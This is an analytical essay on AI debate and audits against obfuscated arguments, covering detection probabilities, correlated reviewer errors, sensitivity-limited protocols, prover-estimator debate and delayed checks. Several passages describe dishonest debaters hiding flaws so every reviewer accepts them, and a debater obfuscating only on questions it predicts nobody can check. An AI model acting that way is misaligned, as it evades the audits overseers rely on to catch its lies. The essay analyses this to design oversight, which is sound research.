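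Checking every step of a million-step argument is realistic when a computer can do it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude, as 17 million lines in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and that an independently written checker took about 28 minutes. A person checking one step a minute would need almost nine working years to check a million.

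Most arguments in a debate are in ordinary language, which proof checkers like Lean cannot check. Even when Lean accepts every step of a proof, the proof might establish something other than the advertised theorem. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, reports that two independent tools also compared the theorem with the accepted statement of the hypothesis.

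The more basic limit is how fast the tree grows. Li and colleagues note that the time needed to explore a full tree is the number of sub-claims per split raised to the power of the depth. At the faster checker's speed, 20 rounds of splitting take a little over two minutes to check, 30 rounds about 40 hours, 40 rounds about four and a half years, and 50 rounds more than 4,000 years. The debate itself gets only a few rounds longer because it follows a single branch.

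An exhaustive audit also requires someone to write out the whole tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, because debate was supposed to make it unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who could check every step would not need a debate at all, and could run a checker over both sides' complete arguments instead. Random audits weaken that objection, since the developer runs the full check in only a small share of debates. But once the tree is too large to write out even once, no audit can be exhaustive, and δ halves with every further round.

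The auditor can sometimes shorten the argument instead. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. An auditor could ask a debater for a shorter version before starting the search. A refusal would be weak evidence of a flaw, though, because some sound arguments are long for good reason.

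### When reviewers make mistakes

A reviewer can overlook a false step or flag a sound one. In an exhaustive search, overlooking a tenth of false steps only lowers δ from 1 to 0.9. Flagging sound steps does much more harm because a long argument has so many of them.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags one in 10,000 sound steps, which would be extraordinarily careful for a person. A sound argument with a million steps then gets about 100 false flags. One false step raises the count to about 101, but the count varies by about ten between audits by chance, so it doesn't help the developer tell the two arguments apart. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flags on the flawed argument mark the flaw.

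If a single flag is enough to reject an argument, the false alarm rate φ rises quickly with length. It is about 10 percent for a sound argument of 1,000 steps, 63 percent for 10,000 steps and over 99.99 percent for 100,000 steps.

A false flag can also condemn a flawed argument, for the wrong reason. This raises δ but does nothing for deterrence. Let d be the chance that the audit finds the real flaw. An argument that escapes this way can still fall to a false flag, so δ = d + (1 − d)φ. Subtracting φ gives

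δ − φ = d(1 − φ).

Deterrence depends on this difference, and false flags can only reduce it. For an exhaustive audit of a million steps, 1 − φ is around 10^−44, so the audit provides almost no deterrence even though it is certain to reach the flaw.

Shallower audits don't avoid the problem. If the reviewer checks 100 of the 1,048,576 leaves, φ is only about 1 percent, but d is about a hundred times smaller than φ. At the smallest penalty that deters flawed arguments, honest debaters would lose an average of about 105G per debate, which matches the 105 false flags that a full check of the argument would raise. With shallow audits, the honest debater's average loss, in units of G, is always close to the number of false flags in the whole argument, so it grows in proportion to the argument's length.

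### Checking the flags again

The obvious remedy is to have a second reviewer check each flag before the developer acts on it. The PCAOB standard treats the wrongful rejection of sound accounts mostly as wasted effort, because further work would ordinarily correct the mistake. If the second reviewer also errs once in 10,000 checks, independently of the first, the 100 false flags fall to about 0.01 on average. That lowers φ to about 1 percent and adds only about a hundred checks to the million already made. If each reviewer recognises a real flaw nine times in ten, δ is still about 0.81.

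*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this kind of repetition can work on a very long task. In its experiment, a small language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each move takes one disk to another of three pegs, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so a single pass would have contained about a thousand errors. The system therefore asked the model for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it finished the puzzle without a mistake.

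Few votes are enough because, under their formula, the number required grows with the logarithm of the puzzle's length. If errors are independent, a lead of three votes turns an error rate of one in a thousand into about one in a billion, and a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four. This would make rechecking practical for even the longest argument that anyone could write out.

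The puzzle was a favourable case, however, because the instructions included a correct strategy, so each move had one right answer that the model usually found. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If reviewers are right about a step 40 percent of the time and otherwise agree on the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer 23 percent of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead picks it less than 2 percent of the time.

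Errors occasionally repeated, even in this uniform task. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. Over the full puzzle, though, before they discarded rambling and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. One move needed 18 votes for no apparent reason. In two of the wrong answers they printed for that move, the model mistook a peg's bottom disk (14) for its top disk (2), and so tried to put disk 13 on that peg.

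A second check removes far fewer false flags when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers rarely err but their errors have a correlation of c, the second repeats a given mistake of the first with a probability of about c. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among language models that judged which of two answers was better. The average was 0.21 for ten judges built on small open models. With that correlation, a second check would leave about 21 of the 100 false flags, instead of the 0.01 expected if errors were independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which would leave about 56 flags. These judges erred far more often than once in 10,000, so the correlations might not hold for more careful reviewers, but they give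 little reason to assume that reviewers' errors are independent.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not solve this. By the measure that Hossain and colleagues use, n judges whose errors have correlation c provide as much independent information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) judges with unrelated errors. At a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above about five. Combining strong and weak models helps more, since the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. But the weak judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would raise many false flags.

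Judges with different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers, and the data cannot separate that from shared blind spots.

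People who build proof checkers have worked hardest to make errors independent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes two checkers that follow the same proven method but run on different underlying software, so that a bug in one is very unlikely to affect the other. Such precautions became more urgent in July 2026, when a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's official checker and an independent one. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error the main one missed. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, defends the use of independent checkers, arguing that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs to pass both programs and that an up-to-date version of the independent checker would have stopped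 it.

That defence works less well against an opponent who is looking for a way past the checks. The two bugs were unrelated, but the false proof exploited both. The part that the official checker never inspected was written in a form that the other checker accepted. Training could lead a debater to do something similar if it rewards arguments that survive the audits. The false step would then tend to be one that every available reviewer accepts. An exhaustive audit would reach that step, but δ would stay close to zero however many times the developer had it checked.

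## How the structure of an argument limits detection

Finding one false step in a very long argument may be hopeless, but some false conclusions need many false steps. If a hundred studies support a drug and one proves worthless, the case for the drug hardly changes. A debater defending a useless drug with a hundred studies would therefore need dozens of bad ones, and an auditor who checked a few at random would probably find one.

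Li and colleagues build a debate protocol on this idea. In their example, an AI system doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge will accept the claim if most papers in the field are correct and support it, so each paper supplies one sub-claim. Suppose the debater says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counts as support. An opponent who picks one of those supporting papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false sub-claim.

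If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false sub-claim is enough to reverse the majority. A random pick might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

### Measuring sensitivity

A conclusion's sensitivity (short for fractional block sensitivity), written ρ, measures this difference. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more. If being wrong about every sub-claim in a set would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this requirement. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls these sets sensitive blocks.

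Suppose the debater counts 66 of 99 papers as support. Overturning the majority takes 17 false sub-claims, which would leave 49 supporting papers. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With more papers in the same proportion, ρ gets closer to 4. If a conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims, a single false one overturns it, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 99.

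In general, if a conclusion needs at least k true sub-claims and the debater asserts t of them, ρ = t/(t − k + 1). The table applies this formula to claims that each rest on 99 sub-claims. The last column shows the chance of reaching a false leaf after three levels of random picks, if every level has the same structure.

| True sub-claims needed | Sub-claims asserted | Sensitivity ρ | Guaranteed chance after three levels |
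|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | Certain |
| 50 | 99 | 1.98 | About 1 in 8 |
| 50 | 66 | Just under 4 | Better than 1 in 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

The same number, ρ, also limits how well a liar can hide. At best, a liar who picks a sensitive block at random and makes everything in it false can lower each sub-claim's chance of being false to 1/ρ. When the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims, the liar falsifies one at random, so each is false one time in 99. When the debater asserts 66 sub-claims and the conclusion needs 50, the liar has to falsify 17, so each is false about one time in four. By a standard theorem on linear programs, the liar's best result always matches the checker's.

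### A protocol that samples down the tree

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, both sides agree before the debate on a limit for ρ, a depth h and a simple rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote.

1. The debater splits its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If these answers don't imply the claim under the agreed rule, the debater loses.
2. The opponent calculates ρ for those answers. If it exceeds the limit, the debater loses.
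3. Otherwise the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The debater must defend its answer to that sub-claim in the next round.
4. After h rounds, the judge checks the last sub-claim directly, and the debater wins if its answer matches the judge's.

Suppose the debater starts with a false answer. At least one of its answers about the sub-claims must be wrong, because the rule would give the right conclusion if they were all right. Correcting the wrong answers would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, the debater starts the next round with a false answer again. After h rounds, the judge catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^−h, whatever the debater's strategy.

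With three levels, this is 1/64 for ρ = 4 and about 1/970,000 for ρ = 99. Both trees can have 970,299 leaves, since each claim splits into 99 sub-claims in both cases.

The opponent only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion. Because it doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false, a dishonest debater gains nothing by hiding the location of a flaw. If the judge makes no mistakes, a debater who gives the right answer, knows the answers to all the sub-claims and keeps ρ below the limit always wins.

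An audit can repeat the procedure and condemn the argument if any run exposes a false answer. When the developer audits a tenth of debates and the penalty is 100G, the margin between δ and φ must be 10 points. At ρ = 4 and depth three, seven runs are enough to reach that margin, and each run takes one human judgment. At ρ = 99 and the same depth, reaching it takes about 102,000 runs.

Judges make mistakes, however. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a fraction e of both true and false leaves. For a single run that reaches a false leaf with probability ρ^−h, the difference δ − φ is (1 − 2e)ρ^−h, and φ is e. At the smallest penalty that deters, honest debaters lose an average of eρ^h/(1 − 2e) times G per debate. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is 0.65G at ρ = 4 and about 9,900G at ρ = 99. These losses grow with ρ^h, which can be far smaller than the number of leaves, the quantity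 they grew with when reviewers sampled leaves blindly.

### Why no audit can do much better

The second main result of Li and colleagues limits every possible audit of a tree whose steps all have a sensitivity of at least ρ. The auditor may see the whole tree, question the debater freely, work with an honest opponent, use unlimited computing power and choose each check in light of the earlier ones. The only restriction is that it can request at most m human judgments on leaves. For any such audit, there is a flawed argument whose chance of being accepted differs from that of the sound argument by at most mρ^−h.

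To see why, consider any audit of a sound argument. Each leaf has some chance of being checked, and these chances add up to at most m. Now suppose a liar chooses at random which leaves to make false, in a way that overturns the conclusion but gives each leaf at most a ρ^−h chance of being false. (At a single split, the liar can keep each sub-claim's chance of being false down to 1/ρ, and repeating this inside each false sub-claim multiplies the factors.) On average over the liar's choices, the audit's chance of checking a false leaf is at most mρ^−h, so at least one choice keeps it that low. Unless the audit checks a false leaf, its results are the same as for the sound argument, and so is its verdict.

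An audit condemns whatever it does not accept, so the gap between the two chances of acceptance is δ − φ. Deterrence requires α(δ − φ)F ≥ G. In the worst case, therefore,

F ≥ Gρ^h/(αm).

If the developer audits one debate in ten and asks for ten human judgments each time, αm is 1 and F must be at least ρ^h times G. That is 64G for the tree with ρ = 4 and about 970,000G for the tree with ρ = 99. (The formula stops being informative once m exceeds ρ^h, because δ − φ can never be higher than 1 and F must be at least G/α in any case.)

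Depth matters as much as sensitivity. In the logical tree with exactly one false leaf among 1,048,576, each claim depends on both of its sub-claims, so ρ is only 2. But the tree has 20 levels, and 2^20 equals the number of leaves. With 100 checks on every debate, the formula therefore gives a penalty of about 10,500G, the same as for random checks. No other way of choosing leaves would have lowered the penalty needed against the worst placement of the flaw.

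Regrouping the steps doesn't help either. If a proof needs all of its 1,024 steps, a debater can present them in one level with ρ = 1,024 or in ten levels with ρ = 2, and ρ^h is 1,024 in both cases. The developer therefore has to limit ρ^h, since a limit of 4 on ρ alone would allow the 20-level tree.

### What the limit assumes

The proof treats the argument as fixed, so its limit on detection does not apply to an auditor who can demand a different argument for the same answer or check the conclusion by other means. The proof also requires the leaves to be different questions, because a single judgment would settle them all if they were the same.

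The lie in the proof is the one that the particular audit is least likely to catch. An obfuscated flaw that arises by accident might be somewhere easier to find, but a developer can't count on this because training rewards whatever the audits miss.

The opponent who helps the auditor knows nothing about the leaves except what human judgments reveal. This matches an obfuscated argument, but the auditor would need far fewer checks if the opponent could recognise the false branch. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be by counting the bits of a debate that a judge must read to decide it correctly. For a problem that a circuit with s components can solve, the judge needs to read at most log(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million components. That result assumes debaters who always find the best move, so the opponent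 leads the judge straight to the error.

The limit also depends on treating human judgment as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an exception for a single AI system with no opponent, where the human judgments follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at only a limited number of points. The system encodes all the answers it relied on in one polynomial and commits to it before the check. If even one answer is false, the polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so a single query at a random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

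A database can be converted into this form, but human judgment probably can't, because the random point usually wouldn't correspond to a question that a person could read. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could get similar access to the inner workings of human judgment, since this would be like reading the code that produces it. They don't rule out a milder departure from the black-box assumption.

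For ordinary judgments, Chen and colleagues also rely on robustness, but they require it of the computation as a whole. If changing up to 1 percent of the human answers can never change the result, a false result requires more than 1 percent of the answers to be false. Two hundred random checks then miss every false answer less than 14 percent of the time, however many levels the computation has. Before the checks, the system has to carry out the whole computation and commit to all the answers. Following one branch of a debate avoids that work.

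### Penalising fragility instead of flaws

In addition to sampling, the protocol changes what makes a debater lose. An auditor who cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument can often still see that the argument would collapse if any one of its thousand sub-claims were false, and this is enough for the debater to lose.

This makes deterrence much easier. Once both sides have agreed on the rule for combining sub-claims, ρ can be calculated without judging whether any sub-claim is true. The check can therefore run on every debate, so α is 1. For fragility, δ is close to 1 and φ is close to 0. F then only has to match G, and taking back the win is usually enough. A dishonest debater can still offer a robust argument for a false answer, but that argument must contain many false sub-claims, which random checks find much more often.

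How well this works outside the theory depends on the agreed rule. With a majority vote among papers, simple arithmetic shows how many must fail before the conclusion does. In an ordinary argument, someone has to judge how many supporting points that would take. A dishonest debater has an incentive to present a chain of reasoning as a vote, so that the conclusion seems to fail only if 17 steps do, when one would be enough. Li and colleagues assume that the judge can easily verify that the rule gives the right answer whenever the sub-claims are right. If judges get this wrong, fragile arguments pass as robust ones and the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet their own robustness condition.

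An argument can contain one essential sub-claim without becoming hopelessly fragile. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of papers and also needs the debater to have interpreted the question correctly. The interpretation gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ from 4 to 5. Over three levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer falls from 1/64 to 1/125. This matters because *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, predicts that most practical computations have at least one point where a single mistake could ruin the whole computation.

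The drawback is that a debater cannot defend a true answer if every argument for it is long and fragile. An honest debater with a sound proof of 100,000 steps loses as surely as a dishonest one with an obfuscated proof of the same length. For those questions, the honest debater's false alarm rate is effectively 1, and the judge cannot learn from the debate's result which answer is true.

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because anyone should be suspicious of an argument that rests on imprecise human judgments and fails if even one of them is wrong. This reasoning is persuasive for their social science example but less so for mathematics or software, where one wrong line can break a whole proof or program and a long chain of necessary steps may be the only argument available. Fragility does no harm in a short chain, such as a 20-step proof, because an auditor can check every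 step.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol grew out of prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each sub-claim is true and doesn't look for a flaw. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim where the estimator's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two continue with that sub-claim, and in the last round the judge decides whether the current sub-claim is true.

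In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's new probabilities with the probability it gave for their parent claim. The prover gains if these are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted and loses if they are inconsistent in the opposite direction. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an estimator that lies early and tells the truth later loses more at the end than it gained earlier.

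The prover must now locate an error. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare obfuscation to a programmer putting all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer doesn't know where they are either. Suppose a prover splits a false claim into 1,000 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each sub-claim a 99.9 percent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the claim being false. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks, the estimator is very likely to be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing.

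An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one in which the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong if every sub-claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could deny a true conclusion by lowering its probability estimate for each of 1,000 necessary sub-claims by a tenth of a percentage point, and no single estimate would be far enough off to earn the prover much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to ensure that honest provers can win, and a dishonest prover cannot profit from an unstable argument.

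Chen, Li and Xun found an error in the original paper's main theorem. The paper had defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead. With this correction, an argument is stable for a given ρ exactly when its sensitivity is at most ρ.

A prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(h+1). For any prover strategy, some estimator limits the average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. With ρ = 4 and h = 3 levels, the whole advantage of honesty is about 1/256. Deep trees, which would otherwise take a lot of computation to search, instead give a weak training signal.

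In the later protocol, prover-estimator debate, the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and far beyond what any computer could handle for 99. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute, and UK AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable. Training would have to find such an estimator in some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, whereas the sampling protocol's guarantee holds for each one.

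In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two must have similar abilities, and that the estimator must in effect know what the prover knows. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails. The sampling protocol avoids this problem because the opponent picks sub-claims at random, so a prover who knows where the flaw is cannot lead the debate away from it.

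### The dispute over what the protocol solves

In the same comments, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change views on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing sound long arguments from obfuscated ones. Nobody had denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples from the original post.

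Irving agreed with her and said his team wanted more experiments with human debaters and datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since the first ones had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related safety questions, was less convinced. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not understood that the problem was only about defending true answers, and he thought the result should change their minds considerably. He also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists.

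For audits, Barnes's point matters more. Neither protocol makes it easier to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Both remove the reward for such arguments, but they also remove it for sound arguments with the same structure. Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how many true answers have robust arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice".

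Barnes thought they might be common. She wrote that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch contains a flaw, if any does. Such a protocol could accept some long and fragile arguments that the present ones reject.

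She objected that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. That was a fair reading of the original definition. The corrected definition allows a claim that needs two sub-claims, which has ρ = 2, but each further level of this kind halves the guaranteed chance of catching a lie. She also made the broader point that an argument must be some combination of stable and compact. This fits the later result well, because ρ^h stays small only if an argument has few levels or very robust ones.

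### Independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed making arguments stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim and taking a majority vote. John von Neumann used this method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each of 99 pieces of evidence has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion billion cases.

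*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 post that had not been checked by anyone who works on debate, shows how much the majority's reliability depends on the pieces of evidence failing independently. Suppose all 99 pieces rely on the same hidden assumption, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. Each piece has the same error rate as before, so spot checks of single pieces find nothing unusual. But all the pieces fail together, so the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, no matter how many more pieces the debater adds.

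Much weaker correlations also matter. If the errors have a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. If each piece has a 10 percent error rate, the majority can still be wrong about 0.6 percent of the time, by the post's worst-case method. The post suggests estimating the correlation from a debater's past record, but notes that a patient adversary could build up a good record first.

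This weakness was already known to UK AISI, which lists the independence of evidence as an open problem and warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) also lists combining correlated evidence as one of the difficulties of judging whether an AI system is aligned.

The corrected definition of stability answers part of the objection. It allows errors to be correlated in any way, so a shared assumption that fails 10 percent of the time cannot break the guarantee. But the guarantee is also weaker. Since ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its sub-claims, the conclusion is never guaranteed to be more reliable than they are, however many the debater supplies.

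Correlated errors among the papers don't make a random check less likely to reach a false sub-claim. A false majority of 66 still needs at least 17 false sub-claims, whether they share one cause or have 17 separate ones. But a reviewer who shares the papers' mistaken assumption may accept the false sub-claim.

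## Catching a false conclusion without finding the flaw

An audit can show that an argument is flawed either by finding a false step or by establishing that the conclusion is false. In the second case, the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, even if nobody finds it. The lower bound of Li and colleagues applies only to an auditor who works through the argument's own leaves.

Barnes's debate with herself about the two pipes illustrates the difference. She could not find the error in her argument from Bernoulli's principle, but someone who built the pipes and measured how far the water went would have learned which answer was right. (The puzzle ignores friction, so the builder would have to keep friction low.)

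Suppose auditors have an independent check for a fifth of all questions, and the check exposes a false answer 90 percent of the time. For the other questions, they search the steps and find the flaw once in a thousand tries. The detection probability δ is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.18. If the developer audits one debate in ten and there are no false alarms, the penalty F must be about 55G, compared with 10,000G if auditors could only search. So δ can be above zero even when auditors cannot locate the flaw, but it averages two very different rates, 0.9 for questions with a check and 0.001 for questions without one.

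### Ways to check an answer

The auditor may find a separate proof of the opposite answer. For example, a primality test can refute the claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than itself, without the auditor examining the dishonest debater's argument tree. Such a proof is often easy to check, and most of the work is in finding it. If a short proof exists, though, the honest debater will probably have given it during the debate. Audits therefore help when finding a proof takes more time or computing power than the debate allowed, mostly in mathematics and software, where people agree on the premises.

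Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can reasonably be 90 percent confident of an answer far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check. An auditor can therefore test a debate's conclusion by asking several specialists for their own answers, without showing them the debate. But the specialists may all make the same mistake, and the auditor would then condemn honest debaters who were right.

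An experiment depends less on anyone's judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a researcher who asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The system has to find the existing studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest, so a false answer could come from misjudging a few of many studies. Without checking any of this, the auditor could run a new randomised trial. By the researcher's quality criteria, it would have to last at least six weeks and measure final exam results.

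Suppose such a trial has an 80 percent chance of exposing a false answer and a 5 percent chance of contradicting a true one. If the developer audits one debate in ten this way, F must be about 13G, and honest debaters lose only about 0.07G per debate. These figures are favorable, but each trial takes months and costs far more than a debate. Experiments also work only for claims with consequences that someone can safely bring about, which rules out carrying out a plan to test whether it would cause a disaster.

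The developer can check some answers by waiting. To audit a forecast of next year's unemployment rate, the developer only has to keep a record of the debate and later look at the figures. The same post discusses Robert Moses, who gained enormous personal power in New York by placing a few key phrases in laws he drafted. The legislators who voted for those laws did not realise how much power they were giving him, and the meaning of the phrases became clear only when he used it. In training, waiting doesn't help with practice debates about laws, because nobody enacts those laws and so there are no later events to observe.

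The developer could also store finished debates and have a more capable model re-examine a sample of them a year or two later. That model might find the false step, but it could also ignore the argument and answer the question afresh. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that someone could verify with about that much power. A later auditor with more power raises this limit. As an extreme example, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 lets a developer reject any argument from 2025 that the hypothesis is false, however long, without reading it.

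Delayed audits probably cover more questions than any of the other checks, but some verdicts may arrive after the debater's training ends. If only a quarter of the stored debates get a verdict before then, δ falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A later verdict can still affect the training of successors, but the debater that made the argument may already be in use or retired.

The developer also needs a reason to believe the stronger model. If it only outputs a verdict that an answer is false, nobody can check that verdict either. The stronger model may also miss the same flaws as the debater, since the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested often made the same errors as one another. A delayed audit is most convincing when the stronger model produces something that others can verify, such as a proof, a failing test or the location of the flaw.

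### Questions that have no check

One objection is that debate is meant for questions where none of these methods work. Barnes and Christiano were concerned with problems that lack "ground truth", an independent record of the right answer. They warned that on such problems, any incentive scheme is likely to reward answers that sound plausible to human supervisors. When answers are easy to check, a developer can train on the check directly. For example, a simple program can determine who won a game of Go, so training a system to play Go doesn't require debate.

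The objection doesn't account for checks that are too expensive to use every time. Suppose a check costs $10,000 and training involves a million debates. Checking all of them would cost $10 billion. If the penalty can be as high as 100G, using a perfect check on one debate in 100 is enough for deterrence. That costs $100 million, or $100 per debate, and the debates provide a training signal for the other 99 percent. Random audits are useful when a developer can afford to check answers only occasionally, as with many scientific and engineering questions.

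The objection holds for questions whose answers no amount of effort could check. For example, no trial or proof can show whether a draft law gives its author too much power, or whether a plan will still look wise in fifty years.

A defender of audits might reply that checking some questions could deter dishonesty on all of them. If a debater cannot tell which answers an auditor can check, it risks the penalty every time it is dishonest. Suppose 10 percent of questions are checkable and the developer checks all of them perfectly. A penalty of 10G then deters obfuscation on every question, including the 90 percent that nobody can check.

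This works only if the debater cannot tell checkable questions from uncheckable ones. If it can, it will argue honestly where a check is likely and obfuscate elsewhere. The table shows the penalty needed to deter obfuscation on questions the debater classifies as uncheckable, assuming it classifies both kinds with equal accuracy.

| Questions the debater classifies correctly | Checkable share of those it calls uncheckable | Smallest penalty that deters |
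|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 10G |
| 80% | 2.7% | 37G |
| 95% | 0.58% | 172G |
| 99% | 0.11% | 892G |
| 100% | 0% | None |

High accuracy seems easy to reach. A question about melting ice has an obvious experiment and a question about a draft law does not, and any system able to debate them could learn the difference. (Training on checkable questions might also produce a general habit of honesty, but that would be a fact about how training generalises, and deterrence could not take credit for it.)

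Delayed audits are harder to predict. A debater in 2025 could hardly have known that a computer-checked proof would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, or which other questions later models would settle. This unpredictability may be the best argument for keeping old debates, but some questions, such as those about values, seem likely to stay unsettled however capable the models become.

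The developer can also write checkable questions that look like uncheckable ones, for example by using factoring. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) point out in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that someone who multiplies two huge numbers already knows the factors that everyone else would have to search for.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests using this inside a debate. When a debater splits a problem into sub-problems, its opponent may challenge it to solve similar ones that the opponent has secretly built around a known solution. If the debater fails, it probably could not have known that its own sub-claims were true. This discredits the argument without showing that any step, or even the conclusion, is false. The post presents the method as a hope, one that holds for some problems and fails for others. It is hard to see how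 anyone could write a draft law that had a hidden right answer but looked like any other draft law.

### The cost of punishing honest mistakes

An audit that checks only the conclusion treats an honest debater who was wrong the same as a dishonest one who obfuscated. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an honest debater picks the right one 80 percent of the time, and a dishonest debater defends the other. A perfect check then rejects 20 percent of honest arguments and 80 percent of dishonest ones. If the developer audits one debate in ten, the penalty F must be about 17 times the gain G to deter obfuscation, and honest debaters lose an average of 0.33G per debate.

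If the honest debater is right only 60 percent of the time, as it might be on harder questions, F rises to 50G and the debater's average loss rises sixfold, to 2G. With G at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, that loss equals the value of a win. The check is perfect in both cases, but the honest debater loses more because it is wrong more often. This matters because difficult questions are the main reason for holding debates.

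Letting debaters state probabilities helps. Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem when a claim had a 98 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater said 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the exaggeration wins 98 percent of the time. They addressed this with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability it believes.

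One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The exaggerating debater then gains 0.02 over its honest opponent in 98 percent of cases but loses 5.3 in the other 2 percent, so it scores about 0.09 lower on average. An honest debater who is unsure can also limit its loss by stating lower confidence. If its answer proves false, it loses five times as much if it said 99 percent as if it said 60 percent.

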